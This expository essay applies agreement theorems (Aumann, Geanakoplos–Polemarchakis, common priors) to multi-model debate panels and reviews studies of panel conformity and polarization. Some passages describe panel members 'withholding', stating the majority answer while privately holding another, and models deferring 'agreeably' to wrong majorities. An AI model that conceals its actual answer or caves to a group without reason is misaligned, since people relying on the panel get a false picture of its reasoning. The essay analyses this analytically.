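# Why agreement theorems fail among real reasoners and what that means for multi-model deliberation

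## What agreement theorems promise and what they assume

An agreement theorem gives conditions under which reasoners must end with equal, or nearly equal, probabilities for the same claim. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved the first one in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). His theorem assumes that two people have a common prior, meaning that they would believe the same things if they had the same information. Each person gathers some evidence of her own and arrives at a posterior, the probability she gives the claim after taking that evidence into account. Aumann showed that the two posteriors must be equal if they are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Neither person has to disclose any evidence.

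Real disputes rarely go this way. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) points out that almost any two people can quickly find something to disagree about, and that the disagreement often hardens once both know about it.

Panels of language models have roughly the opposite problem, in that they agree readily. A panel is a group of models, or of copies of one model, answering the same question. In multi-model deliberation, the members see one another's answers or reasons and may revise their own. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) reports twelve-round debates in which roughly 94–99% of the panels that began divided were unanimous by the last round, compared with about 36% when members reconsidered their answers alone. The panels usually settled on an answer that already had a majority, including when that answer was wrong. Agreement on a panel may therefore mean much less than agreement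 in the theorem.

### States, partitions and opinions

Someone draws a card numbered 1 to 9, and the claim is that the card is a 3 or a 4. In the theory, each number is a *state*, a complete description of how things might be. The claim is an *event*, the set of states in which it is true, here {3,4}. Each number is equally likely, so the prior gives every state probability 1/9.

Two people, Bob and Carly, get partial information. An *information partition* divides the states into cells that do not overlap, and a person learns which cell contains the true state and nothing finer. The example comes from lecture notes by Annie Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*:

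- Bob's cells are {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} and {7,8,9}.
- Carly's cells are {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} and {9}.

Suppose the card is a 1. Bob learns that it is 1, 2 or 3. One of those three states makes the claim true, so his posterior is 1/3. Carly learns that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two of those four states make the claim true, so her posterior is 1/2. In general, Bayes' rule gives a person's posterior as the probability of the part of the event inside their cell, divided by the probability of the cell.

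A person *knows* something when it is true in every state of her cell. When the card is 1, both Bob and Carly know that it is below 5. Something is *common knowledge* when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. "Below 5" is not common knowledge, because Carly does not know that Bob knows it. She cannot exclude a 4, and if the card were a 4, Bob would have learned only that it was 4, 5 or 6.

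We can find what is common knowledge mechanically. We start at the true state and collect every state in Bob's cell, then every state in any of Carly's cells that overlaps those, then every state in any of Bob's cells that overlaps the result, and so on until we add no new states. Starting from 1, Bob's cell takes us up to 3, Carly's up to 4, Bob's up to 6, Carly's up to 8, and Bob's up to 9, so we collect all nine states. Before Bob and Carly speak, their only common knowledge is that the card has a number from 1 to 9.

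The theorem is false without the infinite levels of knowing what the other knows that common knowledge requires. Aumann gives an example with four equally likely states, where the event is {1,4} and the true state is 1. One person can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and the other only whether it is in {1,2,3} or {4}. The first person's posterior is 1/2 and the second's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's posterior, yet they still differ. The second person doesn't know that the first knows the second's posterior, because the second cannot exclude state 3, where the first would be unsure whether it was 1/3 or 1.

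A public announcement can supply the missing levels. *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) illustrates this with children who have muddy foreheads and can see everyone's mud but their own. If there are two children, each already knows that at least one forehead is muddy. A teacher says so aloud and asks who can tell that her own forehead is muddy. Neither can. When the teacher asks again, both can, because each has seen the other fail to answer. The only thing either child learned from the teacher's statement was that the other child now also knew that at least one forehead was muddy.

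### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved, with simple arithmetic, that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal.

1. Let S be the set of states that the chain described above reaches from the true state. S consists of whole cells of Bob's partition. It also consists of whole cells of Carly's.
2. Bob's posterior is common knowledge, so it has the same value, call it b, in every one of his cells inside S. If it took another value somewhere in S, someone along the chain would have to allow for that other value.
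3. In each of those cells, then, the probability of the event within the cell is b times the probability of the cell. Add up over all the cells, and the probability of the event within S is b times the probability of S.
4. Carly's posterior, c, is likewise constant across her cells inside S. The same addition shows that the probability of the event within S is c times the probability of S.
5. Both sums describe the same quantity, so b equals c.

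For example, if a third of the pupils in every classroom of a school wear glasses, then a third of the school does. If we sort the same pupils by the bus they take, we cannot find that half the pupils on every bus wear glasses, because then half the school would. The classrooms and buses are the two partitions, and the school is S.

The proof uses the common prior in step 5. If Bob and Carly assigned different prior probabilities to the states, the two sums would represent different quantities, and b and c would not have to be equal.

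### How exchanged opinions converge

Aumann's result describes a resting point without explaining how anyone reaches it. In *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) supplied a process in which the two people take turns stating their posteriors, each revising after hearing the other's. Here is the whole dialogue for the card, with Bob speaking first. Both know the two partitions but not which cell the other has seen.

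| Speaker | Posterior stated | What a listener can rule out | States left in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9: Bob would have said 0 | 1–6 |
| Carly | 1/2 | 5, 6: Carly would have said 0 | 1–4 |
| Bob | 1/3 | 4: Bob would have said 1 | 1–3 |
| Carly | 1/3 | nothing further | 1–3 |

In the third line, Bob repeats himself, and the repetition changes Carly's mind. If Bob had seen {4,5,6}, he would have concluded from Carly's 1/2 that the card was a 4 and become certain. He did not, so Carly can rule out the 4, and her posterior falls to 1/3. (In Liang's version the two speak simultaneously, but Carly still needs to hear Bob's second 1/3 before she moves.) Carly moves because she has worked out what Bob must have seen to keep giving the same answer, not because she is compromising with him.

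The card is a 1, so the claim is false, but the two settle on 1/3, which is the correct probability given everything they jointly know. The theorem guarantees that they will agree, but not that their shared opinion will be true.

The process has to stop because every announcement that rules something out splits at least one cell. Split cells never rejoin, since these reasoners forget nothing, and a finite partition can be split only finitely many times. According to Liang, the process takes fewer steps than the total number of cells in the two partitions, so fewer than six for Bob and Carly. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also showed that for any number n, there is a case in which the two reasoners repeat the same conflicting opinions for n − 1 steps and then agree at step n.

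Forty years later, the same two economists proved in *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) that any finite sequence of alternating opinions could be the opening of a perfectly rational exchange, provided that whenever one party expresses complete certainty, the other agrees at once. They construct a dialogue in which both parties say 1/4, twice each, and then both move to 3/4. Even ideal reasoners, then, can give equal numbers in one round and still revise them later. An auditor can therefore almost never show from a single transcript, however odd, that a panel's members reasoned badly, since some prior and some pair of partitions would make it consistent with rational reasoning. Evidence of bad reasoning has to come from regularities across many questions.

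### Agreeing without pooling the evidence

Bob and Carly ended with the opinion they would have reached by sharing their information, but people can also agree without reaching that opinion. For example, two people each toss a fair coin out of the other's sight and estimate the probability that the coins landed differently. After seeing their own coin, each says 1/2, because the other coin is equally likely to be heads or tails. Neither learns anything from the other's announcement, because each would have said 1/2 whichever way their coin landed. Their agreement is common knowledge and meets every condition of the theorem. Yet if either had said "mine was heads", the other would have known whether the coins differed.

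Liang presents the same structure with four numbered states, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had established the general possibility in 1982. They added that such cases are rare, because with probability 1 the exchange of posteriors leads in one step to the opinion that the pooled evidence would support. A LessWrong review of their paper, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, explains the rarity with dice. Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and ask whether the two numbers match. Both say 1/6, so neither learns anything about the other's roll. If the dice are instead very slightly unfair, with faces that come up between 16.4% and 17.0% of the time, a player who rolls a 6 says 17.0%, which reveals the roll.

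So the reassuring result depends on reasoners stating their exact probabilities. A reasoner who says "about 17%" or "probably not" leaves out the digits that conveyed the evidence. Among reasoners who round, the coin case may not be rare.

Another example from the same review is closer to what happens on a panel. A coin is equally likely to be biased 90% toward heads or 90% toward tails. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows whether they saw the same one. Both saw heads, so both privately give 90% to the coin's being biased toward heads. Abigail then announces her 90%. She may have seen the other flip, which would give Benjamin new evidence, or the same flip, which would give him none, so he should move to about 94%. If they could find out whether they saw the same flip, they would move to nearly 99% if the flips were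 different and stay at 90% if they were the same, so the value of their agreement as evidence depends on whether they saw the same flip.

### What the proof takes for granted

Aumann's statement of the theorem mentions a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors. The proof uses more than that. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, draws out four further assumptions, each of them something that the parties must *commonly know*:

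- which prior it is that they share;
- that each of them updates by Bayes' rule;
- that anyone who knows a thing knows that she knows it;
- that each of them updates only on truths.

Relax any one of these, Lederman shows, and two people who in fact share a prior, and in fact update correctly, can openly disagree.

His first example has six states and two people, Evens and Odds, who each state the probability that the state is an even number. Evens has a uniform prior and the cells {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, so she always says 1/2. Odds has the cells {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}. In states 1 to 3 his prior is also uniform, and he says 1/3. In states 4 to 6 his prior gives state 5 four times the weight of any other state, so the probability of an even number is (1 + 1)/(1 + 4 + 1), and he again says 1/3. Their answers are common knowledge and differ, even though the two have the same prior if the true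 state is 1. In that state, their shared prior is not common knowledge, because Odds cannot exclude state 3, and in state 3 Evens could not exclude state 4, where Odds would have the other prior.

Copies of one model on a panel share a prior in about as strong a sense as anything could, since they share every parameter. But this does not mean they satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because a member that receives "solutions from other agents" cannot know that those agents are copies of itself, let alone that they know this.

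There are three established explanations for why the theorem fails in practice. The reasoners may start from different priors, they may be unable to carry out the required reasoning, or they may not say what they think. Aumann raised the first two. He allowed that frequent disagreement might be evidence against the idea that rational people share a prior, an idea economists and philosophers still dispute, and added that people may suspect one another of systematic errors in calculation. Cowen and Hanson argued for a version of the third, in which people deceive themselves and break standards of rationality that they hold others to. On a panel, dishonesty can be more direct. A member may state the majority's answer while giving a different one in private, which is called withholding.

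The assumptions sort under these explanations roughly as follows.

| What the theorem needs | Explanation if it fails | How it might fail on a panel |
|---|---|---|
| A common prior | Priors | Models from two developers weigh the same facts differently |
| Common knowledge of which prior it is (Lederman) | Priors | Copies of one model treat each other as strangers |
| Updating by Bayes' rule, with every logical consequence in view | Computation | A member cannot work out what a peer's answer implies |
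| Common knowledge that all update this way (Lederman) | Computation | A member takes a peer's unchanged answer for mere stubbornness |
| Common knowledge that knowing brings knowing that one knows (Lederman) | Computation | A member cannot tell its own sound derivation from a guess |
| Common knowledge that all learn only truths (Lederman) | Computation, or honesty if a peer supplied the falsehood | A member treats an invented fact as evidence |
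| Sincere announcements that the listeners trust | Honesty | A member withholds |

Approximate agreement still follows when some of these conditions are relaxed. Cowen and Hanson review results in which the parties are confident, but not certain, that they heard each other correctly and that both are honest. A small chance of error then permits only a correspondingly small difference of opinion. Other results they review cover reasoners who are imperfect Bayesians or do not see every logical truth. They judge that the common prior is the assumption that matters most. Lederman's countermodels involve larger doubts, so they do not contradict these results. In state 1 Odds gives a third of his probability to state 3, and in state 3 Evens would give half of hers to a state where the priors differ. Mild uncertainty about one's peers is a tolerable departure from the theorem, but panel members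 usually have no idea who their peers are, which is a much larger departure.

### The standard procedure for a panel

Most multi-model deliberation follows a pattern that *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) and *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) both write out formally.

1. In a blind round, each member answers the question before seeing any other answer.
2. Each member receives the others' responses, in many versions with the reasoning as well as the answer.
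3. Each member answers again. It may keep its answer or flip, that is, change it. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The final answer is the one that most members give at the end.

Designers settle the result of a debate in different ways. In the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 46.4% of approaches use a majority vote, 13.4% have a judge evaluate the arguments, and 5.2% weight the votes, for example by confidence.

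The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, gives a case for majority voting. It assumes a question with two possible answers and an odd number of voters, each with the same independent chance p of being right. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. When p is 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three voters, 83.7% with five and 90.1% with nine. If p is below one half, the majority is less likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches zero as the group grows. When p is 0.4, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. With more than two options, the corresponding condition is that each voter is more likely to choose the right answer than any other single answer, which *Debate or Vote* (2025) assumes in its analysis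 of model panels.

The jury theorem depends on voters making errors independently. If three voters are each right with probability 0.7 but always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right with probability 0.7. Chang and Chang (2026) note in *TRACE* that the theorem's guarantee weakens as errors correlate. Discussion before a vote makes each ballot depend on the others, so the vote no longer meets the independence assumption.

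The hope was that discussion would more than make up for this. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, gave the procedure its usual form, mostly using three copies of a ChatGPT model and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic expressions with six two-digit numbers, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 69.0% and debate 81.8%. On grade-school mathematics problems the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, though the margins of error for the vote and the debate overlap. Part of the gain may also have come from extra computation, since members who debate produce more responses than members who answer once. But Du and colleagues also reported questions on which every member began wrong and the panel ended right, which no vote on the blind round could achieve.

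Two of their side observations have held up better than their main numerical results. They found that the models were "agreeable", which they thought might be due to training on human feedback. They also found that prompts that made the models more stubborn about their own solutions led to longer debates and better final answers.

Later theoretical results differ on whether debate helps. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents two of them together. Hu and colleagues proved in 2025 that debate converges to the truth if it starts from a correct seed, while *Debate or Vote* concludes that identical members who exchange answers on equal terms gain nothing on average from one round to the next. The two results rest on different premises, so both can be right.

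### Where the analogy is loose

Chang and Chang say that treating a debating panel as an instance of the Geanakoplos–Polemarchakis dialogue is a modeling assumption, not a theorem. The assumption fits such panels poorly in at least three ways.

What members send one another is different. In the theorem the message is an exact probability. Panel members usually send an answer, with or without reasons. There are exceptions, such as the protocol in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), where each member attaches a confidence score to its initial answers. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, have a small model that shows how much an answer alone can lose. Three fair coins b₁, b₂ and b₃ each take the value +1 or −1. Alice sees the first and third, Bob the second. The probability that the right answer is "yes" is

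0.5 + 0.20·b₁ + 0.15·b₁b₂ + 0.10·b₁b₂b₃.

Suppose the coins are +1, −1 and +1, and the two exchange probabilities. Alice starts with 0.70, since the terms involving Bob's coin average out to zero for her. Bob hears 0.70, infers that the first coin is +1, and answers 0.55. Alice then infers that Bob's coin is −1 and arrives at 0.45. After three messages, they have found that the combined evidence narrowly favors "no". If they exchange only answers, Alice says "yes", and Bob, still above one half, also says "yes". He would have said "yes" with either coin, so Alice learns nothing from his answer and says "yes" again. They agree on the answer that the combined evidence counts against, which happens in a quarter of all cases. Exchanging probabilities instead of answers does not fully solve the problem. When Shi and colleagues had language models state probabilities in a maze task, the raw figures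 often helped no more than bare answers did, because they were poorly calibrated, meaning that they did not match how often the models were right.

Panel members have one advantage over the theorem's ideal reasoners, who never see an argument. They can read a peer's derivation and check it, and a good derivation can do what "mine was heads" does in the coin example. This gives the usual panel a richer channel than Bob and Carly had, provided its members use it to check each other's work and not as a reason to defer.

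The assumption of common knowledge may also fail. Du and colleagues gave each member the other members' solutions and asked for an updated response, but did not tell it that the others had received the same material. A member therefore cannot reason as Carly did when Bob repeated 1/3, because she had to know that Bob had heard her and what he would have said otherwise.

The largest gap concerns private evidence. In the theorem, opinions differ only because information differs, and exchanging opinions is valuable because it conveys information. In the usual debate, as *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) observes, all the members work from one shared question and one shared body of evidence, so talking can do little more than change their answers or how much weight each answer gets. If the agents are copies of one model, the theorem implies that they should agree before any of them speaks.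 They disagree in the blind round because each answer is a random sample from the same distribution, which is how *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* models the answers.

One can stretch the theory to cover reasoners with identical information. Cowen and Hanson argue that a truth-seeker should still listen to such a person, because the other person's conclusion comes from a different mental context, with different starting assumptions and recent thoughts, and an average over many contexts is more reliable than one context picked at random. The same argument applies to sampled chains of reasoning, but it supports averaging, and a vote on the blind answers already does something close to that without any discussion. Discussion can add to the vote only if some member found something in its own attempt, such as a step the others missed or an error in a step they all took, and the others can recognize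 it when they see it.

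## Testing whether the reasoners start from different priors

Reasoners who start from different priors can be honest, apply Bayes' rule perfectly, listen to each other and still disagree. Suppose one person gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. This evidence triples each person's odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The first person's odds go from 9 to 27, a probability of about 0.96. The second person's go from 1/9 to 1/3, a probability of 0.25. Both now think the claim is more likely than they did before, but they still disagree about whether it is probably true.

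After five independent pieces of evidence of that strength, the two reasoners would assign probabilities of 0.9995 and 0.96. A difference of this kind shrinks as they get more evidence, provided they agree on how strong it is. But without a common prior, the agreement theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree based on the evidence they already have.

### Whether rational people must share a prior

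The economist John Harsanyi's work on games with incomplete information made the common prior a standard assumption. He and Aumann both thought that rational people must share one. Cowen and Hanson present the usual argument, which is that beliefs should differ only where information differs. It would be disturbing if two honest jurors heard the same testimony and reached different verdicts because of some personal trait unrelated to the crime. Neither juror has a good reason to think her own trait is the better guide.

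In 1995, the economist Stephen Morris reviewed the arguments for assuming that people share a common prior and found none of them compelling. On the standard account of subjective probability, a person's probabilities describe the bets she would accept, and she is rational as long as those bets are consistent with one another. On this account, two rational people can have different priors, just as they can have different tastes.

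The economist Faruk Gul objected in 1998 that it is unclear what the prior is. In some models, it is what people believed at an early moment, before anyone had private information. Most real disputes had no such moment. People have only their present beliefs, and a theorist constructs a prior to fit them. It is unclear why a prior constructed this way should be the same for everyone.

Aumann replied in the same year that the assumption restricts what people believe now, about the world and about one another, and does not require an earlier time when they held the same beliefs. Other economists made this precise around the same time by showing that, in a finite model, people's present beliefs fit a common prior exactly when there is no bet for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to profit. The pair at 0.9 and 0.1 fail this test, because if they bet a dollar against each other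 at even odds, each expects to gain 80 cents. The result answers Gul's question about what the assumption means, but Morris can still say that two people who take such a bet are both perfectly reasonable.

Cowen and Hanson point out that if any prior is rational, then almost any belief is too, because evidence rarely settles a question completely. The problem arises even within one person, since we can treat someone on Monday and the same person on Tuesday as two reasoners. Bayes' rule in effect requires those two to share a prior. Anyone who thinks it irrational to change one's mind overnight for no reason has therefore accepted a common prior for some pairs of reasoners, and has to explain why the requirement doesn't also apply to different people.

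They also note that a disagreement based on priors should not surprise anyone involved. In the standard models, the priors are common knowledge (Lederman's Evens and Odds example does not assume this). Each party therefore knows what the other would conclude from any given evidence, and knows that the dispute does not come from private information. Few human arguments look like this, since people usually accuse each other of missing something.

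### Where a difference in priors comes from

Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asks what could have made two people's priors differ, such as their careers, friends or kindergarten teachers. Whatever the first influence was, we can go back to the time before it, when by assumption the two had the same prior. Their later "priors" are then posteriors, which they reached by updating that shared prior on different experiences.

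This regress works only if every influence counts as evidence. A teacher may change how a child weighs arguments without giving the child any fact to update on, and a blow to the head can change a belief without being evidence for anything. But someone who attributes a disagreement to such influences must explain why she should keep a belief she holds by accident. Aaronson adds that nobody can rule out having received another baby's prior in a maternity ward mix-up.

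Hanson turned that thought into a formal condition, which Cowen and Hanson summarize. Mary should be able to consider how likely nature was to give her one prior or another, a higher-level opinion they call a pre-prior. Her actual prior should be what she gets by updating her pre-prior on the fact that nature gave her that prior. If she thinks nature could just as easily have given her prior to John and John's to her, the two priors should be the same. Mary can avoid this conclusion if she has grounds for thinking that the process that formed her prior tracked the truth better than the one that formed John's.

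Different priors are a more plausible explanation for disagreement between language models than between people. Two models may differ because one was trained on better sources, and that difference is worth keeping. They may also differ because of random starting parameters or the tastes of the people who rated their answers. Someone running a panel of models usually cannot tell from the answers which of these caused the difference.

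Cowen and Hanson think people can't be born with a separate disagreement on every topic, since people can hold independent opinions on more topics than human DNA has bits to encode. But DNA could encode a single general belief that one reasons better than other people. They cite a survey in which 94% of university professors thought themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague, and another in which almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the ten leaders of their field. Moods, first impressions and the way a question was first put to someone push beliefs in random directions. A person who trusts her own reasoning more than other people's will keep the resulting beliefs, so new disagreements keep arising.

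Such self-favoring priors can be consistent. John may accept that if he had been Mary, he would have thought Mary the better reasoner. But his estimate of who is right then depends on which of them he is, even after accounting for their IQs, education and experience. Cowen and Hanson doubt that this is rational, and they observe that people condemn it in others, as when a school administrator picks his own son for an award. They base their charge of dishonesty on this. The nearest equivalent on a panel would be a model that gives extra weight to its own answers or to those of models of its own kind. Whether models do this is a question about whose answers they follow.

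### How the same evidence can drive people apart

In the first example, the two people agreed about the strength of the evidence. Now suppose two people both give a claim a probability of 0.5, and a source tells them it is true. One thinks the source is right 80% of the time on questions like this, and the other thinks 40%. The first moves to 0.8 and the second to 0.4. They now disagree, even though both applied Bayes' rule correctly.

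These two people gave the claim the same probability but did not have a common prior, because a full prior also covers whether the source is right, and they differed on that. Aaronson notes that people with a truly common prior would assign the same probabilities to every way of reading an ambiguous sentence and every way of weighing evidence. So asking people how likely they think a claim is cannot establish that they share a prior.

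Even an endless record may not settle how reliable a source is, as Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz showed in *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning* (2016). Suppose a source issues an endless series of independent reports on the same claim and answers "true" in 60% of them. Either the claim is true and the source is right 60% of the time, or the claim is false and the source is right 40% of the time. Both explanations fit the record equally well, so further reports can't separate them. Now suppose two people each start out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false. If one initially considers 60% accuracy four times as likely as 40%, and the other considers 40% four times as likely as 60%, the first will end with a probability of 0.8 that the claim is true and the second with 0.2.

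If both people had known the source's accuracy, the reports would have made their beliefs converge. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that even very slight uncertainty about how the evidence arises can leave a large, permanent disagreement, depending on the form of that uncertainty. The remedy is a different kind of evidence, such as the source's record on questions whose answers both people already know.

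### What agreement costs without a common prior

With a common prior, agreement takes fairly little communication. Aaronson proved that two reasoners need to exchange on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound does not depend on how much either of them knows.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior and derives a bound that does depend on the size of the problem. For two agents and one question with D possible states, the number of messages is at most on the order of

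D + 1/(ε²δ²).

If the state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, D is about a million. For N agents and M questions, the bound grows to the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The proof has two phases. In the first, the agents exchange opinions, and each informative message splits a cell of someone's partition, as in the card dialogue between Bob and Carly. Smaller cells leave less room for the priors to differ. Once the partitions are fine enough, a single prior would account for all the agents' current beliefs. Two agents need at most on the order of D splits to reach this point. In the second phase, they behave exactly as if they had shared that prior from the start, so a version of Aaronson's bound applies.

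The term D is only an upper bound, and a better protocol might avoid it. Nayebi also proves that some questions require at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits under any protocol. But the agents in that proof share a prior, so this lower bound doesn't show how much communication different priors add.

The first phase of the proof also has a gap. It assumes that while two agents disagree, a message will eventually surprise one of them and split a cell. The pair at 0.9 and 0.1 is a counterexample. Neither has private information, so each knows in advance what number the other will state, and no cell ever splits. They could exchange numbers forever without changing them. The bound can therefore hold only for agents with enough private information to keep splitting cells while they disagree.

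The counterexample matters because it resembles an ordinary panel, in which every member sees the same question and the same evidence. If the members have different priors, exchanging opinions alone gives an ideal reasoner no reason to update, however many rounds it lasts. If such a panel converges anyway, its members have either learned something from one another's reasoning or conceded for some other reason.

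### Whether models bring priors of their own

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, tried to infer a model's prior from how its answers changed during deliberation. Three copies of one model received a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for possible diseases. In each of five further rounds, every copy received its own previous answer and one neighbor's, then answered again. The experiment ran each of ten cases three times on each of three models, for a total of 90 deliberations.

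If the copies merely averaged their opinions, no probability could ever leave the range in which the copies began. In many runs the probability of the correct disease did leave it, rising above the highest value that any copy had started with. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a fixed hidden opinion, which they call an anchor. In their model, each copy's next opinion is

present opinion + α × (neighbor's opinion − present opinion) + β × (anchor − present opinion).

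They estimated α, β and the anchors from two runs of a case and used them to predict the opinion changes in the third run. In the table, a score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average change.

| Model | Score for plain averaging | Score with an anchor | Cases where the anchor model predicted best |
|---|---|---|---|
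| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.44 | 8 of 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.08 | 7 of 10 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | −0.94 | 2 of 10 |

Only Llama's results clearly support an anchor. Adding one makes the predictions much worse for gpt-oss, and Qwen's results are close to plain averaging. Even for Llama, the anchor may not be a prior in the theorem's sense. A copy that rereads the symptoms five times may work out more of what they imply, and the experiment has no condition in which a copy reconsiders alone. The experiment also never put two different models on one panel. It shows that discussion affects models differently, but not that they weigh the same facts differently.

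### Whether discussion polarizes models

Polarization can mean that opinions move further apart, or that they shift further toward the side the group first favored. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported the second kind in a classic 1969 study, in which groups of people who discussed a question until they agreed ended up more extreme than their members had been on average.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, ran a version of that experiment with language models. Four agents received opinions of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the group leaned positive, with a mean of 1.5. They talked until they agreed, and then each gave its own rating. Across 24 configurations, which varied the model and the wording of the prompts, the mean rating moved by an average of −0.09 points, with a standard deviation of 0.56. The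 average shift is therefore uncertain by roughly 0.2 points either way, which is consistent with a small effect but not a large one. In 21 of the 24 runs, the agents compromised on a final mean between 1 and 2.

Liu and colleagues then tried to produce polarization by adding one sentence to every agent's profile. Four of the five sentences they tested came from theories that predict more polarization. One of these told agents to say what they really thought, which raised speaking turns from 2.5 to 6.2 per run, but the ratings stayed near the middle. Only the fifth sentence, which made agents reluctant to delay the group, had an established effect. It lowered the shift by 0.23 points, as conformity pressure should. Wording mattered almost as much as the theories did, since one version of the basic profile produced a shift of −0.44 by itself.

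The result looks different when agents are given personas. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 406 groups of peers and 365 groups of advisers with a leader. Each agent was a copy of GPT-4o with a persona drawn from a real survey respondent. In selected transcripts, they found that discussion tended to "consolidate and strengthen initial leanings". In one group, four advisers favored a policy certain to save 200 lives, and a fifth favored a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600. Over several rounds, the four went from tentatively supporting the policy to impatiently calling for a final decision. The fifth argued for the gamble until the end, then gave way.

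This is weak evidence of polarization. The prompts told the agents to stay in character, so they held their positions partly because they were instructed to. Zhu and colleagues measured the spread of opinion only at the end, so their results can't show which agents changed their minds. In peer groups facing the gamble, final answers varied more among the models than in matched human groups (variance of 0.203 versus 0.130). The models varied less than people on a task about an adversary's intentions (0.021 versus 0.037) and on one about a rival's proposal (0.013 versus 0.042). Transcripts may also exaggerate how far opinions move. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) describes simulations in which a minority with a fixed stance joins an otherwise neutral group. The neutral agents' wording came to match the minority's closely even where their numerical opinions had shifted only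 moderately.

If personas can keep opinions apart, changing the personas should change the outcome. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, tested this in 991 simulations, most of them with 100 agents on a social network. Prompts set each agent's level of five standard personality traits, including agreeableness and neuroticism, and the agents reported their opinions privately. With the main model, Llama-3.1-8B, most societies drifted toward one side. A typical society of highly agreeable agents ended with a split of 98 to 2. Average opinions grew more extreme, and only 25 of 598 replies went between agents on opposite sides, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline. Highly neurotic agents instead formed two lasting camps, with a split of 51 to 49 in the run the paper illustrates.

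The variety of personalities mattered even more than their average. The variance of opinion was 0.77 below the baseline of 1.26 in societies of near-identical agents and 0.32 above it in the most varied societies. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same pattern more weakly, and Qwen2.5-7B did not show it, so a designer cannot count on varied personas to keep a panel's opinions varied. Every society, including the baseline, had assigned personalities, so the study's two camps are evidence about the effects of personas, not about how models behave without them. On factual questions, the agents barely changed their private estimates after discussion.

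Unlike these studies, *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (Fadel, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of talking from the effect of answering again. The researchers gave 25 copies of a small model different roles and stances on a contested topic, with equal total weight for and against. The copies wrote for ten rounds and read one another's arguments from the second round on. In a matched solo run, the same copies started from the same first-round texts but afterward saw only their own earlier writing. A separate model identified the stances from the texts.

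The variance in the solo agents' stances fell by 44% on average, even without discussion. Copies of one model apparently drift back toward their shared views when only a prompt makes them differ. Discussion reduced the variance further, leaving the groups with less than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 comparisons. The groups also ended with more extreme stances. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side. Three prompt changes meant to protect minority views mostly delayed the collapse by about one round. The assigned stances were balanced, so an assigned majority doesn't explain where the groups ended. A leaning in the model or the roles may have set the direction, with discussion then moving the whole group that way.

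These experiments show little sign of models splitting into opposing camps unless someone assigns them characters or sides that keep them apart. More often, the whole group moves toward one side. The agents were assigned the least in the Llama case of the diagnosis experiment, where copies with no assigned stance moved beyond the range of their starting opinions. (Confidence also rises in debates where members argue assigned sides, but that concerns how they revise their opinions, not their priors.) A one-sided consensus is therefore the likelier danger for someone running a panel. If a panel stays divided, its personas are worth checking before anyone treats the division as a real difference of opinion.

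### A test with identical evidence

The theorem suggests a direct test for different priors, which is to give every member identical evidence and see whether they still disagree in the blind round. Many panels do not meet the identical-evidence condition because their members have different personas, search the web separately or receive different documents.

1. Collect the evidence on each question in one packet. Give every member the same packet and the same instructions, with no persona, assigned side or search tool.
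2. Ask for the probability that a stated claim is true. Ask each model about 20 times in separate conversations, because a single answer is only one sample from what the model might say. Use several wordings, so that a quirk of one prompt does not pass for a prior.
3. Compare the models' averages. Suppose one model averages 0.70 and another 0.55, and each model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.15. With 20 answers from each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.05, so a gap of 0.15 is unlikely to be luck.
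4. Put the same question without the packet, and work out by how much the packet multiplied each model's odds.

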